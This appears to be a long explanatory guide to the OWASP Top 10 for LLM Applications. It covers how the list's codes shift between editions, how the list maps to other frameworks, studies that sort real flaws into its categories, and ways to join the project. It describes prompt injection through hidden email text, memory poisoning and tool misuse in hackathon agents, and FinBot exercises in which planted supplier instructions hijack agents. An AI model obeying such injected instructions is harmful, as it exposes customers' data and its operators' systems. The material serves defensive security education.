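A useful finding includes evidence as well as a label. Respan's tool puts the decisive prompt next to the model's response or the recorded action, and adds a severity and an OWASP identifier. For the furniture shop, the finding would show the stranger's email beside the log of the lookup and the outgoing message. A developer could then repeat the attack to test the repair.

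The label doesn't determine who must be told about the incident. Constantin notes that since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. But the act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. The firm that sold the assistant might have to report a flaw in it, while the shop's decision to give it access to every order would probably fall outside the rule.

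Buyers mostly use the list in supplier questionnaires. "Do you protect against the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs?" is a poor question because every supplier will say yes. A buyer learns more by asking which actions the assistant can take without approval, whose permissions it uses, and which of the ten entries the supplier has tested for and how.

### The codes change with every edition

OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so a code can change its meaning whenever the ranking changes.

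| Code | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
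| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

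Only LLM01 has meant the same thing throughout. Eight of the ten codes have had a different title in every edition.

Suppose a tester examined the furniture shop's assistant in 2025 and wrote "LLM06, high severity". A developer who reads the report in late 2026 and checks the current list will set a spending limit but leave the assistant with access to every order. A developer who finds the 2023 list instead will redact personal data, which is the more dangerous mistake because it sounds so sensible that nobody will question it.

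Such mix-ups are common, even among specialists. In an article on the 2026 edition, Cyber Security News gave unbounded consumption its 2025 code, LLM10. After publishing the 2026 edition, OWASP still listed Slack channels under the old codes, with excessive agency as LLM06. In July 2026, CrowdStrike's guide to the list still explained the 2023 codes and suggested that teams match them to their risk registers.

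Software can make the problem permanent. *OMA mapping*, a page in Amazon Web Services' collection of sample projects, describes a field that holds one code from LLM01 to LLM10 for each risk. The documentation refers to the 2025 edition, but the field doesn't include the year. If the project switches to the 2026 list without converting its records, most of the old codes will point to the wrong risks without any warning.

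Adding the year helps, but people also disagree about the years. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, audited AI projects against the "OWASP Top 10 for 2024". There was no 2024 edition, though OWASP put that year on the download page for version 1.1 of the 2023 list. A page called *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* was online in March 2026, five months before OWASP published the edition it was supposed to explain. The safest form is the code, year and name together, as in "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency", because the reader can then notice if one part is wrong.

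Companies that count their findings each year have a harder problem, because some entries changed in scope as well as number. According to Respan's table, the old plugin entry is now split between excessive agency and supply chain, so no formula can convert those findings and somebody has to reread them. OWASP could prevent most of this trouble by giving each category a permanent identifier and printing the rank separately. The CWE catalogue of software flaws already does this, so CWE-77 means command injection wherever it appears.

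### Mappings to other schemes

Many organisations already use another scheme to track risks or prove that they follow the rules, and they don't want to start again with OWASP's. The 2025 edition linked each entry to other schemes. The 2026 edition replaces those links with one appendix that covers nine schemes (listed by Invicti).

| Scheme | What it contains |
|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems |
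| MITRE ATT&CK | Techniques for attacking computer systems in general |
| MITRE CWE | Types of software flaw |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | US guidance on managing the risks of AI |
| NIST AI 600-1 | A version of that guidance for generative AI |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Safeguards for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Risks of AI agents |
| OWASP GenAI Data Security | Risks to the data that AI systems use |
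| OWASP AIVSS | A method for scoring how severe an AI vulnerability is |

The appendix gives the version of each scheme it used. If NIST renumbers its guidance next year, a reader can at least tell that the mapping refers to the old text.

A separate tool, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to safeguards in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. Some of the 51 overlap. For example, prompt injection and agent goal hijack are largely the same attack. The crosswalk, released on 1 September 2026, grew out of the project's data security initiative. An earlier version, *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, had 41 entries: ten from the 2025 LLM list, ten from the Agentic Top 10 and 21 on data security.

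The furniture shop could trace prompt injection through these mappings as follows:

1. The tester finds LLM01 and checks which edition the mapping uses. For this entry it makes no difference.
2. The tester opens the mapping to MITRE ATLAS, to describe the attack in terms other security teams know. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an independent guide, matches the entry to AML.T0051, "LLM Prompt Injection", and to AML.T0043, on crafting adversarial data. The hidden text in the email is an example of the first.
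3. The compliance officer opens the mapping to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and looks for safeguards the shop already claims to have, such as limits on who can see customer records.
4. The two of them check whether those limits apply to the assistant. If the shop reviews its employees' access every year but has never reviewed the assistant's account, they have found a gap.

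The fourth step is the one that protects customers, and a crosswalk can't replace it. The crosswalk shows which safeguard is relevant, but the shop could hold a valid certificate and still have left the assistant out of every review.

The mappings can also be wrong. The 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks make up to 1,275 combinations to maintain, and the frameworks change on their own schedules. The *Security Policy* of the earlier crosswalk treats a wrong mapping, such as one that cites the wrong article of the EU AI Act, as a security vulnerability that people should report. This is stricter than the policy of most documentation projects, but it is reasonable because a company might rely on the citation to decide what the law requires.

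### Who uses the categories

Use of the categories by outsiders is better evidence of a shared vocabulary than downloads or LinkedIn followers, which measure interest. It is especially good evidence when the categories appear in a document or tool that somebody would have to rewrite if the categories changed.

By that standard, businesses have adopted the list. Amazon's sample project includes the codes in its data format, Respan attaches them to test results, and CrowdStrike explains them to its customers. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, penetration testers use identifiers like "LLM01:2026" in their reports. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes security teams using the list as a coverage checklist when they plan tests. Alpha-Omega's audits are stronger evidence than the vendors' pages, because its reviewers used the list to look for flaws in other people's software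 and had no obvious product to sell with it.

There is less evidence that governments use the categories. The US Department of Health and Human Services cited a draft of the first list in July 2023. OWASP's volunteers wrote the mappings to NIST and the EU AI Act, so the mappings aren't official recognition, and a mapping to a law doesn't mean that the law refers to the list. The founder of another OWASP project, the OWASP AI Exchange, works directly on ISO and European standards, unlike the founder of the LLM Top 10.

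Volunteers in many countries thought the list worth translating. OWASP's page for the initiative offers the 2025 edition in Vietnamese, Japanese, Hindi, Greek and Korean. The five languages OWASP had added by March 2025 bring the total to ten besides English. But the translations on the page predate the 2026 edition, so a team with offices in Hanoi and London could easily be using two sets of codes.

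### How well the categories sort real flaws

The most informative independent test is *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched GitHub's public security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm" and "langchain", and found 295. Of these, 260 affected packages that either exist to run language models or often support them. The team took a random sample of 100, and two researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more entries from the 2025 edition, following written guidelines.

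The raters agreed well before they discussed their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). People with the same instructions can therefore apply the categories fairly consistently, at least to written descriptions of software flaws.

| 2025 entry | Advisories (of 100) | Most common underlying flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Operating system command injection (9) |
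| Excessive agency | 20 | Command injection (8) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Command injection (5) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | None above 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | No limit on resources (5) |
| Improper output handling | 12 | Command injection (4) |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Unsafe loading of stored data (4) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None above 3 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | – |
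| Misinformation | 0 | – |

The two empty categories probably reflect the source, since security advisories seldom record problems such as false answers.

Thirty-seven advisories needed more than one label. Seven needed prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency together. In one of these, an attacker's prompt influenced what the model passed to a tool, and the tool ran it as a command without any check. All three labels are correct, and a database that allowed only one would leave out most of what happened.

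The researchers labelled advisories "miscellaneous" if they fitted none of the categories. They did not report how many there were, but their other figures give a minimum. The table contains 136 labels in total. The 37 advisories with several labels account for at least 81 of these, since seven had three or more. That leaves at most 55 labels for the other 63 advisories, so at least eight must have been miscellaneous. The published counts of how often pairs of labels occurred together suggest about twice as many.

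Supply chain is the least informative of the common labels. A bug in an open-source library is a supply chain risk to everyone who installs the library, but just a bug to the people who wrote it. The label was paired with 37 different types of flaw, so a developer learns little from it about how to make the repair.

The CWE labels have the opposite weakness. Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of coding mistake specific to language models, and most of the flaws were familiar ones, such as command injection. For instance, a flaw in the package spacy-llm let attackers run their own code, and its advisory correctly carried the CWE label for code injection. But that label doesn't show that the attack could arrive through a prompt template. The researchers conclude that the two systems complement each other, and a report on such a flaw should probably use CWE for the mistake in the code and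 OWASP for how an attacker reaches it.

#### Sorting thousands of incidents by machine

The largest test comes from Lambros and Wilson (2026), two of the list's own leaders. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* describes how software sorted the 6,639 reports behind the 2026 ranking into 20 candidate categories: the ten on the list, six new ones, and four narrower ones that the volunteers had folded into existing entries.

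The software did very well on some categories and badly on others. When it labelled a report as prompt injection or supply chain, it was right 93% of the time. For hidden context exposure the figure was 31%, because attackers often expose the hidden instructions in order to write a better injection, and the software struggled to tell the two apart. For vector and embedding weaknesses it was 13%, so about seven of every eight reports in that category belonged elsewhere. (The paper calls this category LLM08, its 2025 code. In the 2026 edition that the paper is about, LLM08 is hidden context exposure.)

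People found the sorting hard too. One reviewer, the project's author, labelled 1,200 reports from the text alone and disagreed with the consensus of three language models on three-quarters of them. After seeing the models' answers, the reviewer still overruled 553, which means the reviewer switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases. Those answers may have revealed something the reviewer had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to the models on close calls. A second reviewer would help show which happened, and Lambros and Wilson name the lack of one as the study's central limitation.

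This looks much worse than the 0.76 in the GitHub study, but the tasks differed. Shifat and colleagues had ten categories, allowed several labels and read only software advisories. Lambros and Wilson had 20 categories, allowed one label per report and included news stories among their sources. A deepfake video that spreads a political lie could go under misinformation, "weaponized LLM abuse" or "cross-modal safety bypass", and the software had to pick one. The comparison suggests that allowing only one label causes much of the trouble, though nobody has tested this directly by sorting the same reports with one label and with several.

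The base classifier also could not reject a report, so it put every one into some category, including the about 38% of the reviewed sample that belonged in none. Lambros and Wilson found that these errors did not change the order of the incident ranking, but the raw counts for the largest categories are too high.

The paper also gives details of the 2026 ranking that OWASP's announcements omit. About 29 people scored the candidates, far fewer than the "hundreds of practitioners" in Invicti's account. (OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition, which is different from scoring the candidates.) Prompt injection ranked 12th by incidents, but its plausible range runs from fourth to 18th, so it may belong in the top ten on that measure. Unbounded consumption was ranked by the vote alone because the incident data could not support an estimate.

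#### Testing models instead of incidents

*Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) describes 100 hostile prompts based on the categories, ten for each. The researchers tried them on five of Meta's Llama models and five versions of Llama Guard, a model that screens for unsafe text. They compared how many attacks each model detected with the time and memory it needed.

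Each category gets the same number of prompts, but ten is too few to compare categories. A model that catches eight of ten could have a true detection rate from about 49% to 94%. Prompts also suit some categories better than others. A prompt can test for prompt injection directly, but it can't show whether somebody tampered with a model file, so a good score under "supply chain" is not evidence that a company's actual suppliers are secure.

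### Overlap, checklists and gaps

Critics have complained about overlapping entries since the first edition, and the GitHub study shows how common the overlap is. Wilson replies that he never meant the entries to be mutually exclusive. That is a fair defence of an awareness document, but a weaker one once people put the codes in databases and count them, as OWASP itself did for the 2026 ranking.

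Mixing causes and effects does more harm than the overlap, because it can lead a team to the wrong fix. At the furniture shop, a manager who sees only "sensitive information disclosure" may buy a product that scans outgoing email and never ask why the assistant could read 200 orders. The 2026 document partly addresses this with a diagram that separates entry points, risks that make an attack worse, and final effects. A company can do the same by giving its reports three fields instead of one. This takes a little longer, and people will still argue about which entry belongs in which field, but the report will record the cause even when the effect gets all the attention.

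Using the list for compliance is riskier. An unsigned set of notes on the list points out that it has no audit procedure or criteria for evidence, and that nobody can derive a test plan directly from its descriptions. Two auditors could assess the furniture shop's assistant and reach opposite conclusions about "excessive agency" without either breaking a rule. OWASP replies that other documents do this job. Its AI Testing Guide has test methods and checklists, and also covers fairness and reliability, while AISVS is for audits. OWASP is right, but if a buyer has heard of only one of its AI documents, it is probably the Top 10.

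The list also leaves out some harms on purpose. More than a third of the reports in Lambros and Wilson's collection (2,394) described problems such as face recognition that misidentifies people or hiring software that discriminates. These problems are serious, but they aren't weaknesses in a language model, and adding them would make the list less useful to developers. A clean result on all ten entries therefore doesn't show that a company's AI is safe in general.

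Other omissions are harder to justify. Among the 20 candidates for 2026, the experts ranked poisoning an agent's memory fourth and attacks through MCP tool connections seventh. Neither got its own entry, while improper output handling and vector weaknesses kept theirs. Memory poisoning and MCP attacks had almost no recorded incidents, but Lambros and Wilson themselves argue that expert opinion should count for more when a threat is new. The Agentic Top 10 does have an entry on memory poisoning, but a developer who gives an ordinary chatbot a memory may not think of it as an agent, and so may not look there.

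## Joining the project and building a career in AI security

People who secure ordinary web applications already have much of the knowledge needed to contribute to the project. Shifat and colleagues found that most flaws in software built on language models were familiar coding mistakes, so a tester who can spot command injection in a shop's website can also spot it in an AI agent. Contributing to the project is one way for testers who are new to language models to gain experience with them and meet people who already have it.

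### From reading the charter to leading an entry

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Becoming a Project Contributor* asks newcomers to read the charter and governance rules, check the licensing terms, choose a working group and join Slack. They don't have to become OWASP members, though the project encourages it because membership supports the foundation. Ads Dawson, who led the work on the 2025 list, said a few people he had spoken to thought they needed a subscription (WE'RE IN!, *Ads Dawson on developing the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models*, 2024 podcast interview).

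OWASP sets no minimum commitment. In the table, the times for reading, reviewing, writing and leading are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | Skill | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the charter and rules | About an hour | None | An idea of whom to ask |
| Join Slack | A few minutes, plus the wait for access | None | Access to the working groups' discussions |
| Attend the open meeting | Once a month | None | News of what each initiative is doing |
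| Follow an initiative | An hour a fortnight for the agent group's call | Enough to follow the discussion | First contacts |
| Review a draft | An evening or two | Practical experience of one part of the subject | Credit as a reviewer |
| Write a passage | Several evenings | The same, plus clear writing | Credit as a contributor, and comments from specialists |
| Lead an entry | Weeks, with fixed deadlines | Broad knowledge, and patience with other people's edits | A public title and perhaps invitations to speak |

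On Slack, newcomers start in a general channel and then join the one for their working group. They can offer to help the initiative's lead straight away or "lurk" for a while. Choosing a quiet subject may help. In 2024 each vulnerability had its own channel, and the one on prompt injection got so busy that Dawson muted it to get his work done.

Each publication typically takes four sprints (short, fixed periods of work), and people can join during any of them. People who join early can influence what a guide covers, while those who join in the last sprint mostly correct it.

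A first contribution can be small. Suppose Mei, who tests web applications for a bank, reads in a draft guide that developers should check every database query an AI agent writes. She knows a check can miss a harmful query, so she suggests also giving the agent a read-only database account. Her suggestion would improve the guide, and writing it takes two sentences and no knowledge of machine learning.

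Mei may not get her name in the guide. OWASP promises in its governance rules to list contributors and reviewers, but on the joining page it promises credit only to "significant" contributors. She should ask the initiative's lead before she spends a weekend on a longer passage. She should also read her employment contract, because the project assumes that contributors own what they submit. They aren't asked to sign anything, but submitting work gives the project a permanent right to distribute it. If the bank owns everything Mei writes about security, she needs its permission first.

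People who propose an entry often end up managing it, which is how Dawson said he came to manage several. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Core Team Member* page, Emmanuel Guilherme, who ran the 2024 call for data, now leads the data security initiative and is the primary author of its 2026 guide to data risks. He works as an IT auditor, so this route is also open to people who don't break into software.

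Answering a survey takes even less time than reviewing. The February 2026 *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Newsletter* invited readers to give their views on the next LLM Top 10. About 29 people scored the candidates. If they did so through this survey, each had more than 3% of the practitioners' vote.

#### Volunteer jobs and talks

The project also advertises unpaid outreach jobs. Its *Volunteer Job Opportunties* page lists a newsletter and social media lead and an events lead, and presents volunteering as a way to "build your career credentials". Each job takes five to ten hours a week, or 6.5 to 13 full-time weeks a year. The *Newsletter & Social Media Marketing Lead (Volunteer)* listing offers public recognition, contacts and marketing experience, and familiarity with AI security is optional. For someone who wants a technical job, reviewing drafts is probably a better use of the time.

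The project evidently needs help. The January 2026 edition of its *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Newsletter* advertised for a newsletter lead and listed a summit from the previous December as an upcoming event. The February edition still advertised the newsletter role.

OWASP encourages people to present its published material in their own way, even if they have no title in the project, as long as they follow the licence. Only the project's officers and approved speakers may speak on its behalf. A newcomer could therefore explain the LLM Top 10 to a local OWASP chapter within weeks of joining, and would probably learn a lot from the questions.

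### Summits, hackathons and FinBot

Contributors meet in person mostly at summits, many of them held alongside large security conferences. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Events* page lists summits at the RSAC Conference in San Francisco in March 2026 and at Infosecurity Europe in London that June, as well as a summit and hackathon in Dubai. About 400 people came to a separate London summit in December 2025, where the project released the Agentic Top 10. The RSAC week also included an open workshop with a hackathon, and a party the project hosted with Straiker, one of its sponsors.

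The project held its first virtual summit in October 2025 after members asked for one. The day's 23 sessions are now on YouTube. The summit also offered continuing professional education credits, which holders of many security certificates need to keep them.

#### Two hours to build an insecure agent

On 1 April 2025 the project held a hackathon in New York where people built insecure agents, "knowingly or unknowingly". According to the project's *Recap from OWASP Gen AI Security Project’s* (2025), the builders ranged from students to senior technical architects and had about two hours. Scanning tools from two companies, Pensar and SPLX, then looked for flaws, and the project matched the flaws to its LLM Top 10 and its guide to agent threats. The recap describes three of the most common findings.

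| What the agent did | Flaw | What a user could do |
|---|---|---|
| Found clinical trials online and matched them to patients in a database | Goal manipulation: the program passed on any request without checking it | Ask it to change a patient's record |
| Summarised text and remembered earlier conversations | Memory poisoning: all users' histories were in one shared store | Guess another user's ID and add false information to that person's history |
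| Wrote and ran database queries | Tool misuse: the program ran the model's queries without checking them | Damage or delete data |

An experienced web tester would recognise all three. The second agent let people use an ID without proving it was theirs, which is an old access control mistake. The recap attributes the other two to missing validation, but Mei's suggestion would protect both databases more reliably.

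The project's main conclusion was that it is "incredibly easy" to write an insecure agent. That may well be true, but the event is weak evidence for it because its goal was to build insecure agents. The recap also doesn't include the number of participants, the number of agents they built or how often each flaw appeared. The results are more useful as teaching material, and the project collects insecure agent code to show developers what to avoid.

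A similar hackathon followed in August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, *OWASP Gen AI Hackathon at DEF CON 33*, promised help from project members and a place in a hall of fame for the three best entries. According to the project's event page, 100 people attended.

#### Attacking a simulated company

People who can't travel can practise on FinBot, a capture-the-flag exercise in which players attack a simulated company and collect a "flag" for each successful attack. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* page describes an earlier version, which covered only attacks that change an agent's goal. The full platform was online by April 2026. Its simulated company uses several AI agents to accept new suppliers, look for fraud, process invoices and send messages, according to the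 project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026).

A player can register as a supplier and put malicious instructions in the company details. These instructions can reach the agents that administrators use and, through shared context, the agents of other customers on the same platform. Players can also set up the tool servers that the agents rely on and see how a false description of a tool misleads an agent. They learn how an attack on one agent can cause damage elsewhere, which they couldn't learn from a single chatbot.

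People can also use FinBot to learn defence. In *OWASP FinBot Lab*, Oakley and Modalavalasa (2026) describe a three-hour workshop they taught at an AI summit run by SANS, a security training organisation. Participants traced which agent had used which tool, caused an unauthorised payment, looked for signs of the attack in the logs and wrote rules to block unsafe actions. Someone applying for a security job could describe that sequence in an interview, which would be more convincing than a list of flags. The launch post gives no figures for players or solved challenges, so it doesn't show which flaws people find hardest.

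### Four contributors' careers

Ads Dawson already had a job at an AI company when he joined the project to improve his skills. He told WE'RE IN! that he had been between jobs, was "incredibly lucky" to find that one, and then saw a LinkedIn post about the new OWASP list. The model developer Cohere listed him as a staff security engineer in August 2024.

By 2025 Dawson was a researcher at Dreadnode, which builds tools for attacking AI systems and for using AI in attacks. In Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks' *Continuous Red Teaming in the AI Era*, he described the job at a model developer as his path into AI, and said he had moved to Dreadnode to work for its chief executive, a role model of his. He did not credit the OWASP project for either job.

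Ads Dawson connected his work on the project with what he learned and with a talk at the 2024 RSA Conference, which he seemed not to have expected to give. His project title has also been useful to him since. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, introduces him on its speaker page, *Ads Dawson*, as technical lead of the LLM Top 10 instead of by his job.

The project probably also helped with a book, the 416-page *AI-Native LLM Security* (Malik, Huang and Dawson, 2025), which has an appendix on the 2025 list. All three had written candidate entries for that list, though they may have already known each other.

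Sandy Dunn had worked in security for two decades. In an interview on the Redefining CyberSecurity podcast, *OWASP LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist*, she recalled that HP hired her in about 2001 to study competitors' office printers. She wondered why nobody seemed to care about the printers' security, and taught herself security by listening to podcasts and trying out scanning tools. She later became chief information security officer at Blue Cross of Idaho and then moved to a startup.

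Dunn was working as a consultant when she wrote the project's checklist for executives. She had met companies that wanted to connect ChatGPT to everything and others that wanted to block it, and thought both were mistaken. A biography in SC Media's *ATT&CK → ATLAS* later listed her as security chief of SPLX, with the checklist and COMPASS among her achievements. SPLX also supported the New York hackathon, so she may have met the company through the project, but the biography doesn't cover how she got the job.

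John Sotiropoulos was head of AI security at the company Kainos in 2025 and had previously been a developer, chief technology officer and chief architect, according to his OWASP conference biography from that year. He now has his own company. He wrote both a book on attacks against AI and the UK government's guide to following its AI security code, according to his OWASP GenAI Security Project page. The code has since become a European standard.

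One of Sotiropoulos's roles clearly depends on OWASP, because he represented the organisation in a US government consortium on AI safety. The biographies don't credit the project with his other roles. British officials might have chosen him for his work on the security of government systems even if he had never edited an OWASP list.

Steve Wilson's book is the clearest example of an opportunity that came from the project. In ITSPmagazine's *Book*, he recalled that an editor at the technical publisher O'Reilly emailed him unexpectedly a couple of months after he had started the list and asked if he wanted to write a book about it. He spent about a year on the book. Exabeam (2024) announced it that September as *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*.

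Wilson was already established in the software industry, though. Techstrong's author page, *Steve Wilson*, lists work on the Java programming language at Sun Microsystems and leadership positions at Citrix and Oracle. He moved from Contrast Security to Exabeam after starting the project, but in the interview he didn't link the move to the project. Exabeam's announcement credits him with more than 25 years of experience "in cybersecurity and AI", although he had worked in security for only two and a half years when he wrote the first draft. The rest may be earlier work on AI, but a reader could easily assume he had worked in security for much longer.

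All four were experienced professionals before they joined. Their careers suggest that the project can help experienced people change specialism and become better known, but not that it can help beginners find a first job. The four also stayed with the project, while most of the original core team left. A fair test of how the project affects careers would follow everyone who signed up in 2023, including those who soon lost interest.

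Joshua Beck, an application security architect, is probably closer to the usual contributor. *OWASP Agentic AI Security*, a page on his website, lists feedback from more experienced people as a benefit of working on the project's agent guides (Beck, 2025). He added the work to his online portfolio in April 2025, before the guides came out.

### Whether employers use the vocabulary

Trainers use the LLM Top 10. In May 2026 SANS (2026) advertised a one-hour webcast that included a walk-through of the list. IEEE, the engineers' association, listed a 45-minute briefing on the 2025 edition. In the briefing, a single poisoned document leads to failures in six of the ten categories. In June 2025 the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced a partnership with CyberRisk Alliance, a business information company, to produce content, events and research together.

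These courses show that training organisations expect security staff to want to learn the subject, but not that employers will prefer applicants who know it. Continuing education credits are even weaker evidence, because people earn them by attending, without being tested on what they learned.

The project measures its reach mainly by members and downloads, which don't show whether employers want AI security skills. The counts do serve as credentials for the project's leaders. For example, CyberRisk Alliance's speaker biography of Scott Clinton mentions that the project grew to more than 20,000 members under his co-leadership.

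Anecdotal evidence suggests some demand for AI security specialists. A chief information security officer who co-hosted a 2025 interview with Dawson said that people in his position were "thirsting" to meet real specialists. He also found it hard to take seriously most people who talk about AI. Public contributions can help applicants show their expertise, because an employer can read what they wrote and how other experts responded. A name in a long list of credits is less useful, so it helps contributors to keep links to their own changes and comments.

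Anyone deciding how much time to invest can check the local job market by reading 50 recent adverts for jobs they would take and counting how many mention the OWASP lists, how many mention a skill such as testing for prompt injection, and how many require a particular certificate. If most mention the skill and few name the list, an evening on FinBot is probably more useful than one spent memorising codes. It also makes sense to check which edition of the list a certificate's syllabus covers before paying for it.

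Dawson advised learning how models work as well as how to attack them. He recommended a course NVIDIA ran at the Black Hat security conference. He also recommended older research papers, because many of the flaws they describe still exist. He had struggled with maths at school and found the papers overwhelming at first, so he pasted the equations into ChatGPT and asked for a simple explanation.

### Who finds it hard to take part

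The work is unpaid, which favours people whose employers let them do it during working hours. Someone with two jobs or small children may never have five spare hours in a week. The project lowers this barrier by charging nothing and accepting small contributions. But the roles that bring titles and invitations, such as leading an entry or an initiative, take sustained work.

Meeting times exclude people more directly. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Meetings* page lists the open meeting at 9 am Pacific time on the second Wednesday of each month, although the governance rules still refer to a meeting every two weeks. The project's *Open Meeting* page lists the agent working group's call, held every two weeks, at 9:30 am Pacific time.

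| City | Open meeting, in December | Agent group's call, in August |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 9:00 am | 9:30 am |
| London | 5:00 pm | 5:30 pm |
| Mumbai | 10:30 pm | 10:00 pm |
| Singapore | 1:00 am, next day | 12:30 am, next day |
| Sydney | 4:00 am, next day | 2:30 am, next day |

These times are fine for the Americas and Europe, tiring for India and close to impossible for East Asia and Australia. Mei can watch a recording of the open meeting, but she can't join the discussion. Slack and the 72-hour wait before a decision help her more, since she can object to a proposal during her own day. Holding every second call at a different time would take no extra resources and would let her meet the people whose drafts she reviews.

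Travel is another obstacle, because the summits and hackathons have mostly been in expensive cities such as San Francisco, London and Dubai. OWASP members got $150 or $250 off a ticket to the 2026 RSAC Conference, which is little help to someone who also needs a flight and a hotel. Virtual summits are much fairer, though it is harder to get to know people on a video call than in person.

English may be the hardest barrier to remove. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Episode 26* (2024) mentions that the team was exploring translation services in December 2024, and volunteers have since translated the 2025 list into several languages. These translations come after the volunteers have made their decisions. A developer in Hanoi can read the 2025 list in Vietnamese, but the joining instructions and the meetings where people propose changes are in English. Translating is at least one way into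 the project for people who speak English and another language, and a good translator will notice unclear sentences that native speakers have missed. Working groups could also accept comments in other languages, since machine translation would be accurate enough for most suggestions.
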